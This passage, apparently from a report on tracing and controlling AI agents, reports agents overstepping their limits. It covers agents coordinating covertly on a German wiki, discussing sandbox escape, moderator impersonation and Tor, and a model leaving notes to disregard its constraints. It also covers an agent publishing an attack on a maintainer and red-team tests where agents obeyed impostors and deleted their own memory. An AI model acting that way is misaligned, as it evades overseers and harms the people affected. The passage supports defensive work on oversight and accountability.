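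The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) also reports that, in a second survey, commissioned by the identity company Aembit, 68 per cent of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) gives one likely reason: 43 per cent of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31 per cent let agents operate under a person's identity. Only 36 per cent gave agents dedicated identities. These groups overlap because many organisations used more than one method. Hash chains don't help here, because a log that attributes an agent's email to Carl is already wrong when it is written.

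### Storage, privacy and retention

Storing the fields needed for attribution is cheap. Suppose the employees of a company like the earlier one start 10,000 agents a day. If each agent takes 50 actions and each record is one kilobyte, somewhat larger than the one for Bob's email, the company stores 500 megabytes a day, or 125 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping that year's records costs $2.50 a month.

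Storing the model's full input before each action takes far more space. If that input averages 200 kilobytes, a year of logs takes 25 terabytes, which costs $500 a month at the same price. A company of that size can still afford this. Privacy is a bigger problem than the expense, because the input includes customers' letters and whatever the agent found out about people like Bob, who never agreed to deal with the shop.

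Logs can also expose secrets, like the API key in Vanderbilt University's public log. A log of an agent's actions may contain passwords and private messages from many sources, which makes it attractive to thieves.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough logs can conflict with *data minimisation*, the principle in privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details or restricting who can read the log, but they haven't established which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

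Hash chains make deletion difficult. If Bob asks the shop to erase his data, removing his entry breaks the chain. The shop can avoid this by storing private details separately and putting only their fingerprints in the log. When it deletes the details, the fingerprints stay and the chain remains valid. A fingerprint of an email address alone would be unsafe, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of likely addresses and look for a match. The shop should combine each detail with a random number before fingerprinting it, and delete the number together with the detail.

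Fingerprints also let the shop keep different parts of its records for different periods. It could use a schedule like this one:

| What the shop keeps | For how long | What it can still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Full text and the model's reading | 30 days | Why the writing agent chose Bob |
| The fields of each record | One year | Which agent wrote to Bob, and for whom |
| Fingerprints | Several years | Whether a surviving copy of a record is genuine |

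A short period protects more people's privacy, but some complaints arrive late. If Bob finds the email in his spam folder after six weeks, the shop can still trace it to Alice but can no longer read the web search that led to him.

When several companies run the agents, the shortest retention period determines how long anyone can follow the whole chain. Suppose an outside company hosts the writing agent and deletes its logs after seven days. If Bob complains on the tenth day, the shop still has Alice's request and the provider still has the message ID, but the entry that connected them is gone. The shop could prevent this by copying the writing agent's records into its own log as soon as each job ends, as Besanson's rule against summaries also requires.

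## Tracing an agent from what it leaves behind

When an operator kept no logs or won't share them, an investigator has to work from what the agent left on other people's systems. That usually means its posts, the names it used, the times it was active and the IP addresses it connected from.

Finding out who was responsible then involves five separate questions, and a clue that helps with one can be worthless for another.

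| Question | Possible clues | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an agent? | Speed, hours of activity, what it writes about itself | Ordinary scripts are fast too, and a person can pose as an agent |
| Which model was it running? | A signature, habits of wording | The operator can switch models, or the agent can name the wrong one |
| Whose network did it use? | IP addresses | Cloud companies rent addresses to many customers |
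| Which operator ran it? | Domains, account names, an admission | Anyone can make up a name |
| On whose instruction did it act? | Prompts, internal logs, the operator's testimony | Outsiders rarely see the prompts, and the operator may lie |

The readers who blamed Anthropic for the AI Village's emails, for example, had the right model but the wrong operator.

### A message board on a dormant wiki

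DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. In the decade before May 2026, it received about 20 edits, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). That month, AI agents working on timed web research tasks started using it to pass each other answers. Their operator, which turned out to be OpenAI, had not meant them to write to the public web.

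*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates. The agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and fell to zero on 22 June. A last burst followed on 1 and 2 July.

Most of this was a flood in the sense used here, because the wiki let anyone edit but the principal had not given permission. Some of it came closer to intrusion. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes posts about possible attacks on the wiki's software and ways to impersonate its moderators. One outside expert called the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disputed that.

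The agents wrote about 18,000 posts in six weeks, or roughly 430 a day, on DseWiki, which had previously received two edits a year. The posts were public, but nobody reported them until 4 September, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their findings. They had found the posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had already known for weeks (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

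A rate limit on the whole wiki could have contained this flood without anyone knowing who was behind it. A limit per name would have stopped very little, because the agents used 3,700 names and averaged about five posts under each. A limit of 50 edits a day across the wiki would have let through at most 2,100 in six weeks, and the wiki's human editors would never have noticed the limit.

### Why the counts differ

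News reports put the number of posts at 15,000, 17,000 or 18,000. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the researchers found about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined, of which roughly 17,000 were suspected agent edits on DseWiki. Reuters wrote "more than 15,000", which is consistent with 17,000. Ars Technica attributed all 18,000 to DseWiki, apparently by mistake.

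The duration also depends on the starting point. It is just under six weeks from the first list of links to the last burst, but nearly eight weeks if counted from the test edits agents had left on another wiki as early as 11 May.

None of these figures is the number of agents, because one agent can sign with several names and several agents can share one. The 3,700 names are what the agents called themselves, and the wiki did not check them.

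### What pointed to OpenAI

The researchers concluded that agents were responsible because the edits came faster than people could make them and mostly concerned technical questions of the kind AI companies use in tests. The posters also called themselves and each other agents. Each of these signs could have another explanation, but a person would have little reason to spend weeks pretending to be thousands of agents on a wiki that nobody read.

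To connect the agents to OpenAI, the researchers had four kinds of evidence:

| Clue | What it supports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About half the names suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | OpenAI as operator | Anyone could type such a name |
| 98.5 per cent of the suspected edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service | Azure as the network | OpenAI is one of many Azure customers |
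| Related traffic came from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's service for fetching web pages | A link to OpenAI's products | ChatGPT's users can make it fetch pages too |
| Visits came from addresses associated with OpenAI | Interest from inside OpenAI | A visitor may be investigating someone else's agents |

The Azure figure looks like the strongest because it is so high, but a high percentage only settles which network the agents used. Its value for identifying the operator depends on how often other operators' agents would also use Azure. In general, a clue changes the odds like this:

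new odds = old odds × P(clue if OpenAI ran the agents) / P(clue if someone else did)

Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that OpenAI and some other operator are equally likely to be running an agent, so the odds are 1 to 1. If OpenAI's agents had an 80 per cent chance of connecting through Azure and other operators' agents had a 20 per cent chance (both figures are invented), an Azure connection would raise the odds for OpenAI to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. The investigator could then multiply those odds by a similar ratio for the names.

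But this works only if the clues are independent. Someone trying to frame OpenAI would choose the names deliberately and might rent servers from Azure for the same reason, so the two clues together do little to rule out an impostor. The visits are more useful, because an impostor can't normally browse from OpenAI's addresses. They also took place before the public knew about the posts, when few people had a reason to look at the wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after such visits. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. That is plausible, but the activity could also have stopped because a test ended on schedule.

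The remaining 1.5 per cent of the edits, about 255, came from other networks. The agents had discussed using Tor, which hides a visitor's address, so some of these edits may have been theirs too.

Outsiders usually have less evidence than this. The wiki's server logs were public, whereas most sites show visitors' addresses only to their administrators. The moderator had deleted many pages, but the researchers could rebuild them from the edit history.

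### What OpenAI confirmed

On 5 September, the day after the report came out, OpenAI acknowledged a "wiki incident, where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the whole statement. This acknowledgement is much stronger evidence of who operated the agents than the earlier clues, since a company has little reason to claim such agents falsely.

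The statement doesn't name the model, list the sites, or say how many posts there were or when OpenAI found out. It calls the incident *misalignment*, meaning that the agents pursued aims their developers did not intend, and says OpenAI considered it similar to behaviour it had already disclosed.

OpenAI's account is also the only source for what the agents were instructed to do. OpenAI says it set the tasks and that the posts were attempts to complete them. Von Arx thought it "extremely unlikely" that OpenAI wanted its agents to coordinate on the open internet. The posts fit that view, but they can't show what was in the agents' prompts. Only OpenAI has the prompts and the agents' *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

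OpenAI's first six incident reports under a new disclosure framework show how much more an operator can find out than an outsider. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a training run in which a model left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI could count 27 instances and quote from the model's chain of thought, which an outsider who found one of those notes on a website could not have done. The wiki was not among the six incidents, and because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI decides which incidents to disclose.

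### Matching names and phrases on other sites

Once investigators know how one group of agents writes, they can search for the same habits elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that within hours of publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the DseWiki data to his AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

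Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and the volunteers haven't linked most of the sites to any company. They can read what the agents wrote but can't tell who ran them. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle this, because "several internet sites" could include almost any of these sites.

A shared task can be better evidence of a common operator than a shared phrase. Nolan describes more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. If DseWiki's agents were working on the same unusual question in the same weeks, a common operator would be likely. The inference would fail if the question came from a public test that several companies use.

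Publication weakened this method because, since 4 September, anyone has been able to copy the agents' names and style, whether as a joke or to make OpenAI look worse. An AI agent that searches the web for the phrases may also find news articles that quote them and count those articles as new sightings. Investigators should therefore give much more weight to posts that a site's own logs or an independent archive recorded before that date.

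Even official records of the incident contain errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. Someone counting incidents by year from these entries would count two, neither in 2026. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated, but that warning is easily lost when someone copies the date into a spreadsheet.

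### Can timing show whether a person was steering?

On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, people assumed that the accounts belonged to agents but disagreed about who had decided what they posted. Users could tell their agents what to write, and a security hole let outsiders post as any agent. So when some agents appeared to found a religion or call for the end of humanity, the posts may not have been spontaneous, though many readers thought they were.

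Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two from the timing of 226,938 posts over 14 days. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. The agent looks at the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. A person can prompt the agent at any moment, which should make the gaps between posts less regular. Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, or CoV:

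CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

The following two invented agents both post every four hours on average.

| Gaps between posts, in hours | Average | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 17, 1 | 4 | 6.50 | 1.63 |

Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and 29.9 per cent fell in between. None of six widely reported phenomena, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos, started with an agent in the autonomous group.

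Li tested the measure on an outage of about 44 hours, when Moltbook went offline after the security hole became known. All its agents had to log in again with new credentials. If irregular agents had people watching over them, they should have come back sooner. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

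This is weaker support than it seems. Elsewhere in the paper the irregular share is 54.8 per cent, so the contrast depends on which agents Li compares. The paper also explains the restart in two incompatible ways. In one passage, regular agents return late because their owners have to notice the outage and log them in. In another, regular agents resume before people do because they need no such help, and the paper uses this to explain why 47.9 per cent of agents looked autonomous in the days after the restart. Even a clear result would mainly show that some owners were more attentive than others. An attentive owner may log an agent in quickly without directing what it writes.

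The measure can misclassify agents in both directions. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, without any human involvement. Its CoV is then

CoV = √(1 − p)

If the agent posts half the time, its CoV is 0.71, too high for the autonomous group. Random skipping alone can't raise the CoV above 1, but an outage can. An agent that posted every four hours for 14 days, except for one 48-hour gap during the shutdown, would have a CoV of 1.11. Unless the calculation excludes that gap, the agent counts as human-influenced. Conversely, a person who writes every post and schedules them four hours apart gets a CoV of zero.

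Other signals do little to confirm the evidence from timing. Li looked for promotional language in the posts and for signs of human control in the owners' profiles, and found that neither was significantly associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that each signal captures a different kind of human influence, but it could equally mean that at least one of them doesn't capture human influence at all. However, when a program grouped the posts by meaning, irregular agents' posts were concentrated in spam and promotional topics. Timing may be informative about a large population of agents, but it is poor evidence about any particular one.

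### Four accounts and a twelve-second gap

Timing worked better for detecting accounts that acted together. Four Moltbook accounts, called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, almost all of them on 5 February. This was about 32 per cent of all comments on the site up to that point. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together on hundreds of the same posts.

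Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. The evidence for coordination is strong, but the evidence for a single controller is weaker. The comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which Li admits counts against a single controller, although one operator could have used many different prompts. The gap also does not identify the operator.

After Moltbook intervened, the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5 per cent. The platform didn't need to know their owner's name to intervene. On 5 February the four accounts averaged about 20 comments a minute each, and an ordinary limit such as GitHub's cap of 500 an hour would have cut their total for the day by more than half.

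A further 174,282 comments, 39 per cent of those Li collected, had no author's name, so nobody can use them to calculate an account's CoV.

### The operator who came forward

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because of a rule that contributions must come from humans. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post, dated 11 February, that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

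People quickly worked out that the account belonged to an agent. Willison (2026) considered the code clearly AI-generated and noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the profile, which matched OpenClaw's lobster theme. Anyone can add emoji to a profile, but the account's quick and elaborate response to a routine rejection also suggested an agent.

The operator was harder to find. Several days into the affair, Shambaugh still described the agent as "of unknown ownership" in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator contacted him anonymously in mid-February, apparently about a week after the attack. According to Shambaugh's account, copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator had kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why. Because the operator chose to write, the public learned the operator's version of events within days, but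 not the operator's name.

The setup described in that account would have frustrated most attempts to trace the agent. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of reach. It also switched between models from several providers, so even if an investigator had identified the model that wrote the attack, that provider's logs would have covered only part of the agent's work.

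According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. If that is true, the operator had allowed the agent to offer code but had not told it to attack anyone who refused it. The claim is weak evidence because the operator is anonymous and has an obvious interest in making it. The agent's prompts would be better evidence if a tamper-evident log with an outside witness showed that nobody had rewritten them afterwards.

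One way to test an anonymous confession is to ask the person confessing to post an agreed phrase from the agent's GitHub account, which an impostor couldn't do. This would show that the person controlled the account on the day of the post, but not who was giving the agent instructions on 11 February.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* notes that some press coverage of the case then attributed AI-invented quotations to the victim, Shambaugh. Readers who wanted to know what he had said about the agent would have had to go back to his own blog.

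## Approval, stop requests and shutting an agent off

The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun claims not to have read its attack on Scott Shambaugh before the agent published it, and let the agent run for another six days. An operator can hold an agent's messages until a person has read them. Stopping an agent sooner requires a way to complain and a way to switch it off. These controls act on one message or one agent, so they can catch a single false email, which would never exceed a rate limit.

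### What approval costs

In the strictest arrangement, the agent can write drafts but not send them. Each draft waits in a queue until a person sends, edits or deletes it. If Alice needs 30 seconds per draft, 200 emails take her

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

Suppose 160 of these emails are replies to customers and 40 go to people the shop has never dealt with. If Alice approves only the emails to new contacts, as Sage's staff do in the AI Village, she needs 20 minutes instead of 100.

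| Rule | Drafts Alice reads | Her time | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 200 | 100 minutes | Nothing is left |
| Approve first contacts | 40 | 20 minutes | 160 replies go out unread |
| Allow only known recipients | 0 | None | 160 replies go out unread, and the mail tool blocks 40 emails |

Approval also makes unwanted email more expensive to send. At $30 an hour, 30 seconds of Alice's time costs 25 cents. If the sender's script costs one cent per message, each message would then cost 26 cents, and recipients would lose about $2 for every dollar the sender spends, instead of $50. But Alice doesn't have to read carefully. At three seconds per draft, she could approve all 200 in ten minutes, and she would probably miss the false ones.

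A draft may also look fine when the recipient is wrong. The email to Bob was an ordinary offer, but Bob wasn't a past customer. The mail tool should look up each recipient and show Alice the result, rather than rely on the agent's description. It should also save a fingerprint of the text and recipients she approved and refuse to send anything else, so that the agent can't change the email after she approves it.

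The shop has to define a first contact carefully. If one approved email makes Bob a known recipient, the agent can then send him any number of emails without anyone at the shop reading them first. It is safer to count him as known only after he replies. The tool also has to check every address on the CC and BCC lines, because a reply to a customer can include strangers.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the mail tool

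Alice could write "never email strangers without approval" in the agent's prompt or have the mail tool enforce it. Sage used a prompt to ban unsolicited email. A prompt can express a standard that takes judgement, such as whether a message offers the recipient substantial value. But the agent may lose the instruction, as Summer Yue's did, or follow a later one that contradicts it. A mail tool can't make that judgement, but it can check an address against a list and block the email regardless of the model's output.

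*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that the check should run outside the agent's own process. It describes checks inside the process as the most common kind and structurally the weakest, because whatever breaks the agent can break the check too. The same team usually maintains both under the same deadlines, and an outsider has little reason to trust the record of what the check blocked. A network filter runs outside the agent, but it can only allow or block all access to the mail service, so it can't allow or block email to Bob specifically.

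Their worked example is a support agent that wants to email a summary to a business contact:

1. A program running beside the agent obtains a short-lived credential for it.
2. The model chooses to send an email and composes the recipient, subject and text.
3. The agent asks a separate authorization service for permission. The service identifies the agent by its connection, so the agent can't simply claim another name.
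4. The service checks the company's policy and whether anyone has switched the agent off. If nobody has defined the requested kind of action, the service refuses it and notes the attempt for an administrator.
5. The service returns its decision and records it in a signed hash chain.

The agent then "proceeds or does not". But if it also has the mail password, it could send the email anyway. The company can prevent this by giving the password only to the mail tool and having the tool send nothing without a permit. Alice's approval can be one condition for the permit.

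The service delays every action slightly, and if it fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that checks inside the process are enough for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions, doesn't deal with outside parties and doesn't need to prove to anyone what it did. An agent that emails strangers doesn't meet these conditions because it deals with outside parties.

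Both authors work for Aurite AI, which built the system. It runs in a few private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes. They do say that one of their components, meant to verify records, verified nothing for 50 days while its status showed it as ready. An operator should therefore test an off switch by using it rather than relying on its displayed status.

### When strangers gave the orders

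*Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen without such checks. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had real email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents ran on OpenClaw, used Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, had unrestricted command-line access, and could edit their own instructions. The team deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The study was exploratory and aimed to find out which failures were possible. Its cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the researchers didn't document every failed attempt.

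The agents obeyed most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look plainly harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed help with a lost email. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

In another test, a researcher who had already made suspicious requests changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the underlying user ID was unchanged and refused. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name. It then followed the impostor's orders to delete the files containing its memory and settings, and accepted new instructions about who was in charge. Deleting those files would also have removed any rule about email stored in them, but not a rule enforced by a separate mail tool.

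After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Chris invented an emergency about a dangerous person and told Ash to warn all its contacts. Ash emailed its full mailing list and others, and within minutes participants were asking about the message. A rule requiring approval for first contacts would not have covered anyone on the list who had already written to Ash. An operator could close this gap by also requiring approval before the same message goes to more than, say, five people.

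Agents sometimes refused instructions. Ash wouldn't forge a sender's address, even when the researcher rephrased the request. In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts supposedly stolen, so a real thief would have given them the same answer.

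### Agents that kept going

Some of the agents' excess messages came from harmless instructions. One agent was told to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly answered emails it had already answered because nobody had specified when the task was finished. The researchers eventually restricted it to unread emails. Requiring approval for first contacts wouldn't have stopped these replies, but a mail tool could allow only one reply to each incoming message.

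In one test, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. One version of *Agents of Chaos* reports that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The web version reports that it lasted about an hour, after which the agents ended their scheduled jobs by themselves. The web version links to the raw logs, so its figure is probably more reliable. In a related test, Ash started two background programs with no end condition. When asked about running ten times as many, it correctly listed the problems but left the two programs running.

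During an argument with a researcher, the agent Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. It had no way to block incoming messages. A stop that relies on the agent to comply can fail in the same way, so the switch has to act on the agent's tools. Oswal and Cadeddu's service checks its switch at every request. If an agent were sending six emails a minute, the service would refuse one within about ten seconds after the switch is flipped, whereas an access token might have kept working for several more minutes.

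The researcher in that argument also pressured Ash into agreeing to leave the Discord server, but Chris overruled the agreement. It would be safer if a stranger's request could only make an agent stop contacting that stranger. The operator should decide whether to shut the agent down, and the platform should be able to shut it down on its own service.

### How a recipient can stop the messages

The standard for one-click unsubscribing, RFC 8058, dates from 2017. The sender adds two headers to each email:

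```
List-Unsubscribe: <https://bookshop.example/stop/7c1f>
List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

Bob's mail program can then show an unsubscribe button. When he clicks it, the program or his mail provider sends a request to that web address, and the shop removes him. The code 7c1f identifies Bob and the mailing, so he doesn't have to log in. The request uses POST, the web's method for submitting data, because spam filters often open links to inspect them and would otherwise unsubscribe people by accident. The DKIM signature has to cover both headers so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

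Google requires one-click unsubscribe headers only for bulk senders' marketing messages, but they work just as well in a single email. An agent typing into Gmail's compose window can't add these headers, so it needs a sending tool that can. The tool should also accept a plain reply as a stop request, such as the "Stop." that Guido van Rossum sent to the AI Village.

The shop should record every stop request in one *stop-contact list* for all its agents. If 50 agents each kept their own list, Bob might have to unsubscribe 50 times. iLands avoids this with an unsubscribe option that covers all its agents. The tool has to check the list just before it sends each email. Otherwise, an email that Alice approved on Monday could go out on Wednesday to someone who opted out on Tuesday.

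The shop also has to keep Bob on the list if he asks it to erase his data, because otherwise it could contact him again. It can store a fingerprint of his address computed with a secret key, which lets the shop recognise the address but doesn't reveal it to someone who steals only the list. The list won't protect him on other services unless the shop knows his accounts there.

When someone unsubscribes, the shop doesn't learn what was wrong with the email. If Bob received a false claim about a first edition, he needs an address where a person reads complaints and can correct the claim for everyone who got it. The agent shouldn't handle this mailbox alone, because it might be answering complaints about itself.

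### Slowing, suspending and revoking

When complaints continue, the operator or platform can restrict the agent in stages. The following thresholds are only an illustration for an agent that normally sends up to 20 emails a day.

| Step | What triggers it | What happens | How the agent returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Two complaints in a week, or repeated attempts to send a refused email | Five emails a day, all approved by a person | After a week without further complaints |
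| Suspend | A third complaint while slowed, or an email that bypassed the stop-contact list | The mail tool refuses everything and keeps the drafts | After a person finds and fixes the cause |
| Revoke | The same fault after a suspension, or an operator who ignores complaints for a week | The operator or platform withdraws the agent's credential | Only with a new credential, after a fresh review |

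The first step is mild because complaints can be wrong. Two spiteful recipients could slow the agent but not shut it down. A complaint count also suits a small sender better than a percentage, since one complaint in 20 emails is already 5 per cent. If the agent threatens someone or an impostor gains control of it, the operator should skip the first step and suspend the agent.

Suspension comes before revocation partly because it is easy to undo and gives the operator time to copy the agent's logs before anyone deletes its account. Suspension has to cover scheduled jobs and helper agents as well, since background programs like Ash's can keep running after the conversation that started them has ended.

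All these steps come after some harm has been done. If the first complaint arrives after two days, an agent limited to 20 emails a day will have sent at most 40, while one using a paid Workspace account's full allowance could have sent 4,000.

### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia, where bots have been editing since 2002, combines most of these controls. Rules may differ between language editions, but the English edition's bot policy requires a separate account whose name makes clear that it is automated, and a user page that prominently identifies the operator's own account. The operator doesn't have to give a legal name but is answerable for the bot and has to repair any damage it does.

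Before a bot may edit, its operator describes the task on a public page, where any editor can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group typically allows a short supervised trial and then approves or declines the task. The group's members are volunteers with technical experience, chosen by the community. A new task usually needs a new approval. Operators can run a few test edits without approval in a sandbox, a page for experiments.

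Approved bots normally stay below 20 edits a minute unless they have explicit permission to go faster. Many have a stop button on their user page that other editors can press. If the button fails or the matter is urgent, an administrator can block the account. Administrators may also block an unapproved bot without warning. The policy also encourages bots that deliver newsletters to let people opt out.

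The speed limit gives less protection than the trial. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an archived discussion from the policy's talk page, a volunteer says he checked his watchlist one morning and found that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Its rate of about eight edits a minute was well under the limit. Another editor replied that trials usually ended after 50 or 100 edits, which the faulty bot would have reached in about six or twelve minutes.

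The system needs constant work from volunteers, who discuss applications, watch trials, notice faults and decide when to block a bot. Operators must review their bots' trial edits and answer questions promptly, and shouldn't use the bot's account to do so. Recent changes, the public list of new edits, hides approved bots' edits by default, so editors rely heavily on the earlier review.

### The agents that didn't apply

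AI agents fit Wikipedia's bot policy badly. It generally forbids unsupervised bots to make changes that need human judgement, even spelling corrections, because of the risk of errors. Exceptions require evidence that the bot will make no errors, or the community's agreement to let it run anyway. An agent that writes articles could hardly meet that standard. In March 2026 editors also banned text generated by language models from new and existing articles. The exceptions include suggestions for improving one's own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said the site wouldn't let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (AFP, *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). He thought agents could still be useful for alerting editors to obscure news.

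In early March an agent called TomWikiAssist started writing articles without approval. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who review new articles recognised the style and flagged the agent on 6 March. The agent then admitted that it ran on Claude and OpenClaw. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

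Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page. Less than a week later, the agent answered a question on its talk page about its purpose and named its alleged operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it didn't work, and the agent accused the editor of harassment. Records on GitHub suggested that its operator had changed the code in the meantime. Like a prompt, the string worked only if the agent's software responded to it. The block continued to hold because Wikipedia enforced it. Editors then barred the agent from its talk page as well, and it complained on a blog and on Moltbook. In a blog passage quoted by Gizmodo, it called the original block fair because it "hadn't filed for approval" and was "editing at scale".

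Several editors pointed out that a speed limit would never identify an agent that works at a human pace. The approval rule applies at any speed, but someone has to recognise the agent first. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses that hid its origin. It stopped without arguing when they blocked it.

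Volunteers also have to deal with text people paste in from chatbots. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, the volunteer Ellia Lebleu says that a detection program flagged about one in five new articles and drafts as AI-written in late 2025, and 15 or 16 per cent by early 2026. She considers these figures low estimates. The share may have fallen because of the new rules or because AI text became harder to detect. The figures don't show how many of the texts came from agents.

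On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported edits that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. Nobody had sought approval for the edits, according to its report, *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). Almost all were tests in sandboxes, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation found no evidence that its systems or data had been compromised.

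The agents put far more strain on the Foundation's servers by reading than by editing. They made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches a database of facts. The Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Under the bot policy, operators who want large parts of Wikipedia should download a ready-made copy, but the policy's approval process covers edits and other logged actions, not reading. Volunteers can undo a bad edit and block the account that made it, but blocking an account doesn't stop an agent from reading pages, because reading doesn't require one. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) quotes Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, who wants AI companies to make their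 agents easy to identify so that non-profit sites can choose how to deal with them.

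## What the law forbids and who answers for the agent

Wikipedia's administrators can block an agent without going to court. People who want compensation, or an order that binds the agent's operator, have to show that somebody broke a law. American courts worked out much of what that requires before AI agents existed, in disputes over messages that people had sent or organised.

### Six emails to Intel's staff

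Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails to the company's employees over 21 months, criticising how it treated its workers. Each went to thousands of addresses, and by his group's account as many as 35,000. He broke no security barrier, and he removed anyone who asked from his list. But he used different computers to get around Intel's attempts to block him, and he sent another mailing after Intel demanded in writing that he stop.

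Intel sued Hamidi over emails he had sent to its computers, claiming *trespass to chattels*, the wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. Two lower courts agreed and barred him from sending more. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a majority of the California Supreme Court reversed, holding that sending email is trespass to chattels only if it damages the computer system or impairs how it works. Intel's system had delivered the emails as designed.

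Intel had also claimed harm from the time its staff spent reading and blocking the emails. The majority replied that employees' time isn't the company's property. It called the argument about blocking circular, because any plaintiff could then create an injury by taking steps to prevent one.

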